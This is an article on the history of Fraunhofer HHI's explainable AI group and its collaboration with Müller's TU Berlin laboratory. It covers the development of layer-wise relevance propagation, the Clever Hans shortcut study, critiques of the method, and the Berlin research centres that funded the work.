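# The Explainable AI Group at Fraunhofer HHI and Its Ties to TU Berlin

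## The two institutions and the founding of the group in 2014

The computer scientist Wojciech Samek founded the Machine Learning Group at Fraunhofer HHI (the HHI group) in Berlin in 2014. Fraunhofer HHI, in full the Fraunhofer Institute for Telecommunications, Heinrich Hertz Institute, is a public institute for applied research, mainly in photonics, video and wireless technology. The group became known for its work on explainable AI, methods that show what a trained model has learned or why it gave a particular output. Its best-known result is layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining the decisions of neural networks. Samek and his colleagues developed it with Klaus-Robert Müller's laboratory at Technische Universität Berlin (TU Berlin), which is also called the Machine Learning Group. In 2021 the HHI group became a department, where Sebastian Lapuschkin has led the explainable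 AI group since.

Telecommunications engineers had their own reasons to want machine learning. Thomas Wiegand, the institute's executive director, gave one in his slides *Machine Learning and Communication*, from about the end of 2016. A video standard such as H.265 specifies only the decoder, which turns a stream of bits back into pictures. Manufacturers write their own encoders, which have to search through many ways of describing each picture for one that saves bits without taking too long. Wiegand proposed to learn that search from natural video, under fixed limits on bit rate and computing time, and reported a 40 percent speed-up as a first result. Some months later, in *The Convergence of Machine Learning and Communications*, Samek, Stanczak and Wiegand (2017) argued more broadly that engineers can use the huge amounts of traffic data networks generate to design and manage those networks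 better, and that end-to-end training makes it possible to optimise the parts of a communication system together.

Both documents date from at least two years after the founding, so they are better evidence of why the institute kept and enlarged the group than of why it set the group up in 2014.

### Fraunhofer HHI and the Fraunhofer model

According to Fraunhofer HHI's *History of HHI*, the institute began in 1928 as a center for research on oscillations, including telegraphy and telephone engineering. In 1933 it lost the name of the physicist Heinrich Hertz because he had Jewish ancestors. It started again under the old name in 1945, became a telecommunications company owned by the State of Berlin and the Federal Republic in 1975, and joined Fraunhofer in 2003. Wiegand's slides list an annual budget of 50 million euros and 450 researchers, and include the claim that every second bit on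 the internet touches video or photonic technology from HHI.

The Fraunhofer Society is a nonprofit organisation, founded in 1949, that does applied research for companies and public bodies. It has 74 institutes and independent research units in Germany, with more than 30,000 employees. According to Fraunhofer's *Finances*, the institutes have three sources of money: base funding, publicly funded projects that they compete for, and industry, which buys research and pays licence fees for their inventions. The federal research ministry and the state governments pay the base funding in a ratio of 90 to 10, and the institutes use it for early research that no customer has ordered yet. Base funding may not exceed a third of the budget. In 2025, projects and contracts brought in 71.1 percent of the operating budget, with 31.0 percent from industry, 30.1 percent from German federal and state project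 grants, and the rest from other sources such as the European Union.

A university chair in Germany is a professorship with its own staff, and its holder teaches. An older edition of Fraunhofer's *Finances* stated that public grants pay for almost 100 percent of pure basic research at universities, while Fraunhofer earns roughly 70 percent of its income through contract research. Much of that contract money is also public. Through base funding and project grants, governments in Germany covered about 59 percent of Fraunhofer's operating budget in 2025. But individual research groups face different pressures. A Fraunhofer group has to keep winning projects and is expected to produce results that industry or the public can use within five to ten years, while a professor can keep working on a question that nobody has commissioned.

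HHI and TU Berlin were already linked through Wiegand, who heads TU Berlin's Chair of Image Communication. Fraunhofer HHI dates his appointment as its executive director to 2014, the year Samek arrived. Wiegand's field is video compression. *Brilliant Videos Everywhere*, a page from the Deutscher Zukunftspreis, the German president's prize for technology and innovation, presents Wiegand, Detlev Marpe and Heiko Schwarz as a team from both institutions and credits them with decisive contributions to efficient video coding.

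### Müller's laboratory before 2014

Müller had also worked at both Fraunhofer and TU Berlin, and for longer. After a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Karlsruhe in 1992, he went to GMD FIRST, a Berlin institute of Germany's national research centre for computing, and began building a group for intelligent data analysis. The later dates come from *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller*, a profile published by BIFOLD, the Berlin AI institute he now co-directs. He spent a year in Tokyo, headed the data analysis group from 1995 to 2008, and became a full professor at the University of Potsdam in 2003. GMD FIRST became Fraunhofer FIRST in 2001, and Müller took the machine learning chair at TU Berlin in 2006, so for two years he ran a Fraunhofer department and a university laboratory at once. His career was a precedent for the arrangement that grew up around Samek after 2014, in which a Fraunhofer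 group and a university laboratory shared problems and authors.

Kernel methods were one of two subjects that dominated Müller's work before 2014. These methods compare pairs of data points using a similarity function, which lets linear algorithms find curved patterns. Müller's most-cited paper, from 1998, applied this idea to principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in which data vary. Exaly's *List of Publications by Year in descending order* (2024) gives 6,336 citations for that paper and 2,811 for a 2001 introduction to kernel-based learning.

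The other subject was the brain-computer interface, a system that reads a person's intentions from brain signals and passes them to a computer, for example to steer a wheelchair. The signals usually come from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. TU Berlin, the Charité hospital and Fraunhofer FIRST ran the Berlin Brain-Computer Interface project together, as the heading of BBCI's *Publications* indicates. A persistent difficulty was that EEG signals drift, for example when a user gets tired or loses concentration, so a system calibrated in the first few minutes fits later signals badly. *Analysis of Nonstationarities in EEG Signals for Improving Brain-Computer Interface Performance* (Krauledat, 2008), a TU Berlin thesis that Müller examined, dealt with this problem, as did Samek's thesis six years later.

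### Samek's doctorate and the move to HHI

Samek studied computer science from 2004 to 2010 at Humboldt University in Berlin, Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh and the University of Edinburgh. His speaker biography for the Applied Machine Learning Days conference, *Wojciech Samek*, also lists a stay at NASA's Ames Research Center in 2009 and several short stays at ATR International, a research institute in Kyoto, in 2012 and 2013. He received his doctorate from TU Berlin in 2014.

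The thesis, Samek's *On robust spatial filtering of EEG in nonstationary environments* (2014), has nothing to do with explaining neural networks. Its subject is a step in the processing of brain signals. Each electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of many brain sources, muscle activity and noise. A spatial filter is a list of weights, one per electrode, and the weighted sum of all the channels gives a single, more informative signal. The usual way to choose the weights is a method called common spatial patterns. Suppose the system must tell two mental states apart, such as imagining a movement of the left hand and of the right. Let Σ₁ and Σ₂ be the covariance matrices of the recordings in the two states, that is, tables of how strongly the channels vary and vary together. The method looks for the weight vector w that makes the ratio

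wᵀΣ₁w / wᵀΣ₂w

as large as possible, so that the filtered signal varies strongly in the first state and weakly in the second.

A few bad values, such as those from a loose electrode, may inflate the covariance estimates so that the filter fits the fault. In the 2013 conference paper *Robust Spatial Filtering with Beta Divergence*, Samek, Blythe and colleagues recast the search for w as a search for the projection that maximizes the divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the two states. They chose the beta divergence, which gives outliers less influence, and tested the method on artificial data and on EEG recordings from 80 people. In a summary of the dissertation, Samek (2016) describes a family of such algorithms and notes that the ideas apply to other problems in machine learning and signal processing.

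Müller almost certainly supervised Samek's thesis, although the German National Library's entry names him, Cuntai Guan and Fabien Lotte without giving their roles. The 2013 paper, which Müller co-authored, places Samek in Müller's laboratory, and the thesis continues a topic that the laboratory had pursued for years. Guan and Lotte, who both work on brain-computer interfaces, were probably the outside examiners.

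Samek moved to HHI in the year he completed his doctorate. He founded the Machine Learning Group there in 2014, according to the conference biography *Wojciech Samek* and the AMLD biography, though speakers commonly supply such texts themselves. A 2015 conference paper offers some independent support. It lists Samek and Müller under two groups in the same Berlin postal district, one at HHI and one at TU Berlin, both called "Machine Learning Group". The HHI group therefore existed under that name within about a year of Samek's arrival. Samek also remained connected to TU Berlin through teaching. The course list on Fraunhofer HHI's *Wojciech Samek* begins with a TU Berlin seminar on machine learning for biomedical engineering in the summer of 2014 and includes courses there in most of the following semesters.

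The biographies do not record who offered Samek the post or whether it was meant for a particular project. Wiegand seems most likely to have made the offer, since he was the new director and soon became a regular co-author of Samek's, but this is an inference from dates and author lists.

### The first members and their subjects

The group was part of HHI's video coding department. The earliest firm evidence of this is the 2016 summary of the thesis, in which Samek gave his address as the Department of Video Coding & Analytics. By January 2020 the department's name included the group's subject, and Fraunhofer HHI (2020) called it Video Coding and Machine Learning.

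The group's first members are harder to identify because its early web pages list papers, not staff. The best evidence is the names that recur beside Samek's on papers from 2015 to 2017, including Lapuschkin and Leila Arras on explanation, Vignesh Srinivasan on video and Sebastian Bosse on image quality. However, co-authors did not necessarily belong to the group. Thomas Schierl and Cornelius Hellge, who appear on several of the video papers, head a different group at HHI, Multimedia Communications, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Video Coding Technologies*.

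Much of the early work supported the department's work on video. Fraunhofer HHI's *Machine Learning & Communications* describes algorithms that analyse video without fully decoding it. They can use information already in the compressed file, such as motion vectors, which record how far a block of the picture has shifted since an earlier frame. A program that tracks a person or recognises an action can read these directly instead of reconstructing every pixel. The saved computation matters when there is a lot of video to search. In 2016, Samek and colleagues from the neighbouring group published a tracker for H.265 streams and compared action recognition on compressed and decoded video.

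Samek's training and the institute's business met most directly in work on image quality. A video encoder saves bits by discarding detail, ideally without viewers noticing. Engineers can ask viewers what they see, which is slow, or try to measure their response. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *analysis of biomedical data*, the group used EEG to look for brain signals that track perceived quality. Bosse, Samek, Müller, Wiegand and others published one such study in 2017, based on the brain's rhythmic response to a regularly repeating image. That same year, a smaller team that included the same four trained deep neural networks to predict perceived quality, either from the image alone or by comparing it with the undistorted original. Fraunhofer HHI's *Deep Learning* lists this paper alongside others on text analysis and on detecting morphed faces, which blend photographs of different people.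 Both image-quality papers included Müller from TU Berlin and Wiegand from the institute's leadership, so the cooperation between the two sides clearly extended well beyond explainable AI.

These subjects also fit Fraunhofer's funding model, since makers of codecs and cameras have a clear use for them. In 2014 it was less obvious who would pay for research on explanation, although the problem it addressed was growing.

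### The black-box problem

A deep neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, multiplied by weights set in training, and passes the result through a nonlinear function to the next layer. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but there are millions of them, and no single one explains the network's output. Wiegand's slides illustrate the difficulty with a system that sorts medical images into "cancer" and "no cancer", followed by the question of whether we trust the machine. A high score on test images does not answer that question, because if the images of sick patients happen to share some irrelevant mark, a network can score well by detecting the mark, and test images from the same collection will not expose the error. Fraunhofer HHI's *Interpretable Machine Learning* asks what in a particular input made the trained network arrive at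 a particular response. Samek had written a book chapter on recognising visual concepts in pictures with Müller, Alexander Binder and Motoaki Kawanabe, which appeared in 2014. In July 2015 Samek, Müller, Binder and three co-authors published the paper that introduced layer-wise relevance propagation.

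## The joint research with TU Berlin that produced layer-wise relevance propagation

The paper *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced a way to calculate how much each pixel of an image contributed to a classifier's output. PLOS ONE published the paper on 10 July 2015 but had received the manuscript on 19 May 2014, the year Samek moved to HHI. The research therefore probably began in Müller's laboratory, before HHI had much of a group.

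Two patent applications fit this order of events. Binder, Klauschen and Müller had one pending on pixel-wise visualisation for bag-of-words classifiers, an older technique that describes an image by statistics of its small patches. Its number dates from 2013, and it does not deal with neural networks. The researchers who wrote the paper submitted the second, on relevance scores for neural networks, and its number dates from 2015.

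The first author, Sebastian Bach, now leads the XAI group under the name Sebastian Lapuschkin. Fraunhofer HHI's list of Lapuschkin's publications includes the 2015 paper under "Bach S", and both surnames appear on papers from 2016. Bach and Binder contributed equally to the 2015 paper. The table lists the affiliations, funding and contributions that Bach and colleagues declared.

| Author | Affiliation | Funding | Theory or running of experiments |
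|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Bach | HHI group; Müller's laboratory | PROSEC project | Both |
| Alexander Binder | Müller's laboratory; Singapore University of Technology and Design | Federal economics ministry | Both |
| Grégoire Montavon | Müller's laboratory | TU Berlin, as an employee | Both |
| Frederick Klauschen | Charité hospital, Berlin | Human Frontier Science Program | Neither |
| Klaus-Robert Müller | Müller's laboratory; Korea University | Federal economics ministry; BBDC; a Korean research programme | Neither |
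| Wojciech Samek | HHI group; Müller's laboratory | Federal research ministry, for brain-computer interfaces | Theory |

All six helped design the experiments and write the paper. Five, including both members of the HHI group, belonged to Müller's laboratory. Samek's grant was for brain-computer interfaces, the subject of his doctorate. The funding statement lists no money from Fraunhofer.

### How relevance propagation works

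Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a trained network and one input, and leaves the network unchanged. The network first processes the image in the usual way and produces a score f(x) for some class, such as "rooster". LRP then divides this score among the neurons of the layer below, divides their shares among the next layer down, and continues until it reaches the pixels. The share that a neuron or pixel receives is its relevance, R. A conservation rule requires the relevance in every layer to add up to the same total:

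f(x) = … = Σₖ R(k) = Σᵢ R(i) = … = Σ R(pixels)

Here k runs over the neurons of one layer and i over those of the layer below. Conservation alone does not determine how relevance is divided among the inputs. Bach and colleagues construct a formula that satisfies conservation but gives every input's relevance the same sign as the output, so nothing in the image could count as evidence against the class.

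Their basic rule follows what happened when the network processed the image. Neuron i has an activation a(i), and the connection from i to k has a weight w(ik), so i contributed a(i)w(ik) to the sum that k received. LRP sends relevance back in the same proportions:

R(i←k) = R(k) · a(i)w(ik) / Σₕ a(h)w(hk)

The sum in the denominator covers all the neurons h that feed into k. A neuron's relevance is the total it receives from all the neurons it feeds.

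Suppose a neuron has relevance 6 and its three inputs contributed 3, 2 and −1. The contributions add up to 4, so the inputs receive 6 · 3/4 = 4.5, 6 · 2/4 = 3 and 6 · (−1)/4 = −1.5. These sum to 6, as conservation requires, and the third input gets negative relevance because its contribution had the opposite sign from the other two.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3, −2 and −0.99, for example, add up to 0.01, so the inputs receive 1,800, −1,200 and −594. The total is still 6, but the individual numbers are useless. One remedy is a stabiliser, a constant that moves the denominator away from zero. With a stabiliser of 1 in the original example, the denominator is 5 and the inputs receive 3.6, 2.4 and −1.2. These add up to 4.8, so 1.2 of the relevance is lost. A neuron's bias, a constant that it adds to its inputs, may also absorb relevance.

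Another remedy is to treat positive and negative contributions separately. In the version that Bach and colleagues tried on photographs, the positive inputs share twice the neuron's relevance and the negative inputs share minus one times it. The three inputs in the example then receive 7.2, 4.8 and −6. These values still add up to the neuron's relevance, but the third input, which had contributed only −1, now has half as much relevance in absolute value as the other two together.

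The choice of rule affects the heatmap, the image that shows each pixel's relevance as a colour. On photographs, a small stabiliser gave fine detail and a good deal of negative relevance, while a large one gave coarser heatmaps with less negative relevance. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by its constraints and left the exact rule to the user. They called their rules heuristic and asked whether mathematical analysis could justify them. Montavon, Lapuschkin, Binder, Samek and Müller offered a justification in 2017 with deep Taylor decomposition, which derives propagation rules from linear approximations within the network.

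### The pixel-flipping test

A heatmap can look sensible to people and still misrepresent the network. To test LRP's heatmaps, Bach and colleagues altered the pixels marked as important and watched how the network's output changed. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their network had three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons each and classified 99.2 percent of the digits correctly. White pixels had the value −1 and black pixels 1, so they could flip a pixel's colour by multiplying its value by −1.

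When the researchers flipped the most relevant pixels first, the network's score for the correct digit fell quickly, and eventually the network classified the image as another digit. When they started with pixels whose relevance was near zero, the score fell much more slowly. Some of the most relevant pixels lay outside the pen strokes, and flipping these turned a three into an eight. The blank space on the left of a three is evidence that it is not an eight, so the researchers chose not to judge heatmaps by how well they trace an object's outline.

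The researchers described their pixel-flipping analysis as semi-quantitative and conceded that digits slightly favour the method, since people and networks probably recognise them by similar features. The test compared different flipping orders, including a random one. It showed that relevance ranks pixels meaningfully, but did not establish that LRP ranks them better than earlier methods.

### Who was first, and who takes the credit

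Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains* (2025) presents LRP as "the first method to systematically explain the decisions of neural networks". BIFOLD's parallel version, which has the same title, words the claim slightly differently. The claim is too strong, and some of the evidence against it comes from Müller's own laboratory.

Baehrens, Müller and four co-authors posted *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* in December 2009, and it appeared in a journal the following year. They explained a decision using the gradient of the class probability, a list of numbers that shows how fast the probability would change if each input changed slightly. They proposed this for any classification method, and their examples included a nearest-neighbour classifier for iris flowers and a support vector machine, a kernel method, that distinguished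 handwritten twos from eights.

Researchers had also explained deep networks before 2015. Bach and colleagues discuss two papers from 2013. In one, Zeiler and Fergus projected the activity of a convolutional network, the usual type for images, back through its layers to the pixels, a technique called deconvolution. In the other, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman made saliency maps from the gradient of the class score. Bach and colleagues also cite surveys from 2003 and 2004 of methods ecologists used to measure how much each input matters to a neural network.

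LRP divides the score that the network actually gave among the pixels, whereas a gradient shows which pixels would change the score most if altered. A pixel with the value zero adds nothing to a weighted sum, so it gets no relevance under the basic rule, however steep its gradient. But in a network of rectified linear units, which pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with zero, the basic rule without biases gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value. Bach and colleagues added the conservation principle, a choice of rules that depart from the gradient, and a procedure that also works for functions with no gradient.

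BIFOLD's own news overview uses the more defensible wording "one of the first methods". Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) are similarly restrained in their review, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*. They treat LRP as one of four families of methods, alongside simpler local models, occlusion (covering parts of an image) and gradient-based techniques, and warn readers of a slight bias towards their own work.

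The institutions also divide the credit differently. The two versions of the 2025 article name both institutions and describe a team led by Müller and Samek, but they use the name "TU Berlin/BIFOLD", although BIFOLD did not exist until 2020. On Fraunhofer HHI's *Research Topics* page, the XAI group writes that "our group" introduced LRP with collaborators from TU Berlin and the University of Oslo. No author gave an Oslo affiliation in 2015, so this probably refers to a post Binder held later. In a speech at BIFOLD's launch in January 2020, later published by BIFOLD, Müller recalled the complaint that deep learning was a black box and said "We could change that here in our centre", without mentioning HHI.

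The paper's declarations best support the account of layer-wise relevance propagation as joint work. Müller's laboratory has the larger claim to the method, based on affiliations and the earlier work on gradients and bag-of-words classifiers. But Bach and Samek, who also belonged to the HHI group, helped develop the theory, and Bach ran many of the experiments. The description "led by Müller and Samek" reflects the two men's seniority more than the division of labour, since Bach, Binder and Montavon did the most varied work.

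### The Clever Hans study

Clever Hans was a horse that became famous in Berlin in the early 1900s because it seemed to do arithmetic, when it was actually responding to small, unintended movements by its questioners. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used the name for models that reach correct answers by relying on an accidental cue. Wäldchen was the only one of the six authors who had not worked on the 2015 paper.

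A heatmap explains one decision, and nobody can inspect thousands of them by eye. The study therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups. It first computes a heatmap for each image of a class, such as horses. Spectral clustering then links each heatmap to those most like it and identifies groups with many links inside them and few to other heatmaps. Each group may correspond to a different strategy that the classifier uses, and a person needs to look at only a few examples from each.

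According to *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, which repeats the analysis to demonstrate newer tools, the researchers applied SpRAy to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of labelled photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, a line of text with a copyright mark, and the classifier used this tag to recognise horses. BIFOLD reports that the classifier no longer recognised the horse once the researchers removed the tag, and that it changed its answer from car to horse when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car.

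These two interventions are better evidence than the heatmaps because they show the tag's effect directly and do not depend on LRP being right. A good test score would not have revealed the fault, and *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a recent review, argues that standard validation misses such shortcuts. A person using SpRAy must still notice that a group of heatmaps is suspicious, and a cue spread across the whole picture, such as a colour tint, would presumably be harder to spot than a tag.

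The classifier in the horse example used Fisher vectors, a refined form of the bag-of-words technique, for which the 2015 paper had also supplied propagation rules. It was not a neural network, although HHI and BIFOLD tell the story in articles about explaining neural networks. The example therefore shows that LRP can expose a shortcut in an older kind of model. Lapuschkin, Müller and others later looked for similar faults in deep networks and for ways to remove them.

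Samek and Müller also edited two books together. The first, *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2019), surveys the field and includes an overview of LRP by five of its inventors. BIFOLD's *Wojciech Samek and Klaus-Robert Mueller Published new book on XAI* reports more than 300,000 downloads of it. The second, *xxAI – Beyond Explainable AI* (2022), grew out of a 2020 conference workshop and had four other editors. Several of its chapters use explanations to make models more robust or efficient.

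### Criticisms and replies

Some of the first serious criticism of LRP came from Müller's laboratory. Kindermans, Schütt, Müller and colleagues showed in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) that LRP and two related methods do not give the theoretically correct explanation even for a linear model. They found this worrying because a linear model is the simplest neural network.

Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and a second records only the noise. A model can recover the signal by subtracting the second reading from the first. If the signal is 4 and the noise is 3, the readings are 7 and 3, and the output is 4. The basic LRP rule gives the sensors relevances of 7 and −3, even though the second records no signal. Spatial filters for EEG, the subject of Samek's thesis, can also use one electrode to cancel noise in another. Kindermans and colleagues proposed the methods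 PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which are theoretically sound for linear models.

Whether 7 and −3 is a mistake depends on what the explanation is for. It correctly describes how the model calculated its output, but it misleads anyone who wants to know where in the data the signal lies, such as a doctor reading a heatmap to find diseased tissue. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes a similar view of such failures in general, attributing them to users who apply a method to a question it was not designed to answer.

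*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), by Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues at Google Brain and TU Berlin, raised a related problem. They added a constant to all the input data in a way that did not affect the model, and numerous explanation methods then gave misleading results. In the two-sensor example, for instance, adding 10 to both readings leaves their difference at 4, but the basic rule now gives relevances of 17 and −13. Such an explanation depends on where the measuring scale has its zero, which is partly a matter of convention for image data.

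The researchers continued to work together despite these disputes. In 2019, Kindermans and three other TU Berlin researchers who had co-written both critical papers published iNNvestigate, a software library of explanation methods, with Lapuschkin, Montavon, Samek and Müller.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019), which Sixt and colleagues presented at a conference in 2020, contains a more damaging objection to LRP and other methods that modify backpropagation, the standard procedure for passing gradients back through a network. Sixt and colleagues found that many such methods produce heatmaps that hardly depend on the network's later layers, the ones that separate one class from another. The heatmap for "cat" may then look much like the heatmap for "dog".

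The cause is easiest to see with rules that pass on only positive relevance. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each sends 60 percent of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40 percent to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. Starting on the right gives the mirror image, so after a few layers the starting point barely matters. Negative relevance can prevent this convergence, and methods that rely on the plain gradient avoid it. The objection therefore applies to some LRP rules much more than to others.

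The Berlin researchers already knew that the heatmaps were not specific enough to a class. Sixt and colleagues cite work by Kohlbrenner, Lapuschkin, Samek and others, and by Montavon and others, among earlier attempts to fix this. Sixt and colleagues think these attempts improved the results without identifying the cause.

Other critics tested the methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, which ruins its decisions, and checking whether the heatmaps changed. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that modified backpropagation methods often produce nearly identical heatmaps before and after, though it also credits them with detecting accidental cues. Its explanation is that the heatmaps show which input information the network used and do not score the inputs.

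Binder, Müller, Samek, Lapuschkin and two co-authors answered in 2023 with a paper on the shortcomings of tests that randomise a network from the top layer down. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it on its *Sebastian Lapuschkin* page among that year's papers at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. One weakness is that a method drawing random noise would pass such tests, because its pictures would differ every time. Randomising only the top layers also leaves the activity of the lower layers unchanged, and LRP uses that activity, so its heatmaps can be expected to keep some resemblance.

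This reply weakens the case for ranking explanation methods by randomisation alone. It does not affect the convergence that Sixt and colleagues described, which follows from the arithmetic of the rules, not from any test. In 2024 Lapuschkin, Anna Hedström and two others published an attempt to repair the randomisation tests.

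## From research group to department: BBDC, BIFOLD and the TU Berlin professorship

In 2014 the HHI group and Müller's laboratory shared people and papers but had hardly any organisational ties. Those ties developed gradually, through three publicly funded research centres led from TU Berlin and, in 2022, a professorship for Samek.

### The Berlin Big Data Center

The first of these centres was the Berlin Big Data Center (BBDC), which the federal research ministry presented at the CeBIT computer fair in March 2014. As Soto (2014) reported in *BMBF sets up a big data center of excellence*, the centre's speaker was Volker Markl, the head of TU Berlin's database group, and Müller was vice speaker. The centre was meant to merge machine learning with data management, two fields that had developed separately. Gauß-Allianz's *Infobrief Nr. 32* (2014), a newsletter on supercomputing, describes a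 planned "declarative" open-source system, in which users state what they want to calculate and the software works out how to spread the work over many computers and keep running when one fails. The test cases came from materials research, medicine and online marketplaces for information.

Fraunhofer HHI was an associated partner of the original consortium rather than one of its five members, according to the page *Berlin Big Data Center (BBDC)* by BHT, a Berlin university of applied sciences that was a member. In German research grants, an associated partner usually takes part without receiving money. This fits the 2015 LRP paper, in which only Müller named BBDC as a funder. In *I want to move beyond purely ‘Explaining’ AI*, a 2022 interview with BIFOLD, Samek said he had supported BIFOLD and its predecessors from the very beginning. In the first phase, he could have done so through HHI's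 associate status or through Müller's laboratory, to which he also belonged.

HHI's position improved in the second phase, from October 2018 to September 2021. Fraunhofer HHI's *BBDC* presents the centre as one of HHI's own projects, with federal funding. The Charité hospital also moved up from associate to partner. The research now included data that arrive in a continuous stream and must be processed immediately, which called for signal processing, a field HHI knew well from video.

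The same page lists three publications, all from 2016 and 2017, so they cannot be results of the second phase. They show that HHI researchers were working on BBDC subjects before HHI had a project there. Two are about analysing compressed video. The third, which comes closest to the centre's purpose, is about hash codes, short strings of bits that help a computer find similar items quickly in a large collection. Samek, Müller and Markl are among its authors.

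### The Berlin Center for Machine Learning

In October 2018, TU Berlin (2018) announced the Berlin Center for Machine Learning (BZML), with Müller as speaker and Markl as co-speaker. The federal research ministry was to provide about €8.5 million over four years, backdated to 1 August. BZML was to advance the theory of machine learning, find new applications, and contribute to research in biomedicine, communications and the digital humanities. Its fourth aim was to make machine learning methods understandable so that they could move from basic research into use in industry and science. Samek and Müller had been working on understandable methods for years, and the stated reason for this aim was close to Fraunhofer's own focus on applied research.

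This time HHI was a partner from the start. DZHK, the German Centre for Cardiovascular Research, names it among twelve cooperating institutions. An equal split of the €8.5 million would have given each about €180,000 a year, roughly enough for two researchers, though the real shares surely differed.

According to Fraunhofer HHI's *BZML*, the institute worked on reliable machine learning. The researchers looked for ways to build prior knowledge into models, for example to protect them against adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an input that make a model give a wrong answer. This publication list also includes work from before the grant, such as a general introduction to explainable AI that Samek, Wiegand and Müller published in 2017, and a defence against adversarial attacks from May 2018. Only a 2020 paper on detecting morphed faces falls within the project's dates,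 and all its authors except Samek come from outside the circle around Müller. Such lists are weak evidence of what the grant paid for.

### BIFOLD and what permanent funding changed

In January 2020 the federal and Berlin governments merged the two centres into the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), led by Markl and Müller. According to TU Berlin (2020), an additional €18 million brought federal funding for 2019 to 2022 to more than €32 million. The state of Berlin promised eight new AI professorships at TU Berlin and the Freie Universität. Anja Karliczek, then the federal research minister, said BIFOLD would also concentrate on transparency and explainability, and that this set Germany apart from AI research on other continents. When Samek founded his group six years earlier, it was unclear who would pay for research on explanation.

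The older grants continued after the merger. Fraunhofer HHI's *Projects* lists BBDC until September 2021, BZML until July 2022 and BIFOLD from January 2020, so for well over a year HHI had three separate projects under what was officially one institute.

All of this was project funding, which has an end date. Staff paid from it must leave when it runs out unless someone wins another grant, and a university can hardly appoint a professor for life on that basis. Since 1 July 2022 BIFOLD has had institutional funding, a yearly budget with no planned end. TU Berlin's *Millionenförderung für KI-Forschung „made in Berlin“* (2022) gives the amount as €22 million a year, half from the federal government and half from Berlin. Federal project money had averaged about €8 million a year, so the federal contribution rose by more than a third. The federal government and five states had agreed in November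 2020 to make five AI centres permanent. After a scientific review they set the centres' budgets at €19.2 million to €22 million, and BIFOLD received the maximum.

Fraunhofer HHI's *Strong in research & excellently connected* (2025) reports that BIFOLD grew from 87 employees in 2022 to almost 240 in September 2025, 92 of them doctoral students. BIFOLD and its partners created five new professorships in that time and planned three more for 2026. BIFOLD's own page lists fewer staff, with more than 150 employees in 14 research groups. The page is undated, so its figure may be older, or it may leave out some categories of staff.

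Charité, not HHI, became BIFOLD's institutional partner. The national programme did not rule out Fraunhofer institutes. idw's 2022 overview *Die Kompetenzzentren im Überblick* shows that two of them run the Lamarr Institute in Dortmund and Bonn, another of the five centres, jointly with two universities. BIFOLD's link to Fraunhofer is through individual researchers. It gives the title of fellow to researchers whose main post is at another university or research institute, or at Charité. News items on BIFOLD's page *Prof. Dr. Wojciech Samek* describe him as a principal investigator in December 2020 and as a fellow from March 2021. None of BIFOLD's 14 groups has the same subject as his TU Berlin chair, so the fellowship looks like an affiliation without a budget.

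HHI received federal money from BIFOLD's predecessor centres, through BBDC's second phase and BZML. It still lists BIFOLD as a current project of its AI department, which suggests that it received some BIFOLD funding at least until 2022. But the €22 million a year belongs to BIFOLD at TU Berlin, and the announcement mentions no share for HHI. If HHI benefits from that money today, it probably does so indirectly, through joint projects and through doctoral students whom BIFOLD employs and HHI researchers help to supervise.

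### A department of its own

BIFOLD announced the new department of Artificial Intelligence at HHI, with Samek as its head, on an undated page. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *Wojciech Samek appointed Professor of Machine Learning and Communication at TU Berlin* (2022), the group became a regular department in 2021. BIFOLD already called Samek head of the department in a news item of 24 March 2021, so HHI founded it between 1 January and that date.

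The stated reason was to move more of the research on explainable AI and neural network compression into industry. Samek described the mission as making AI "truly trustable and in all aspects practicable", in close collaboration with BIFOLD. In the announcement, Müller called Samek "a true AI hot shot".

Size was probably also a reason, though nobody mentions it. The department's project list shows twelve projects that began between July 2018 and December 2020, all still running at the start of 2021. They covered satellite data on air quality, lymph node analysis, sensors for dealing with urban heat, and sports broadcasting, among other topics. Little of this work was closely related to video coding, so it fit poorly in a department named after that field.

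Three groups make up the department, according to Fraunhofer HHI. The Explainable Artificial Intelligence group (the XAI group) has Samek and Lapuschkin as its heads. Jackie Ma leads Applied Machine Learning, which develops and tests network designs for practical tasks. Efficient Deep Learning, under Karsten Müller, works on compression and on training that is distributed over many devices. (Karsten Müller is not Klaus-Robert Müller.)

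Sources differ slightly on who leads the department. Samek's BIFOLD profile describes him as "jointly heading" the department and the XAI group. Fraunhofer HHI's German contact page, *Personen und Kontakt*, points to Wiegand as the other head of the department. But it gives Wiegand the same two titles as Samek, including head of the XAI group, and the same telephone number, so someone may have copied Samek's entry and changed only the name and photograph. A Fraunhofer HHI staff list from March 2026 names Samek as the department's only head and Lapuschkin as the second head of the XAI group. Wiegand may have formally held the post at some stage, but in practice Samek leads the department.

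### Compressing neural networks

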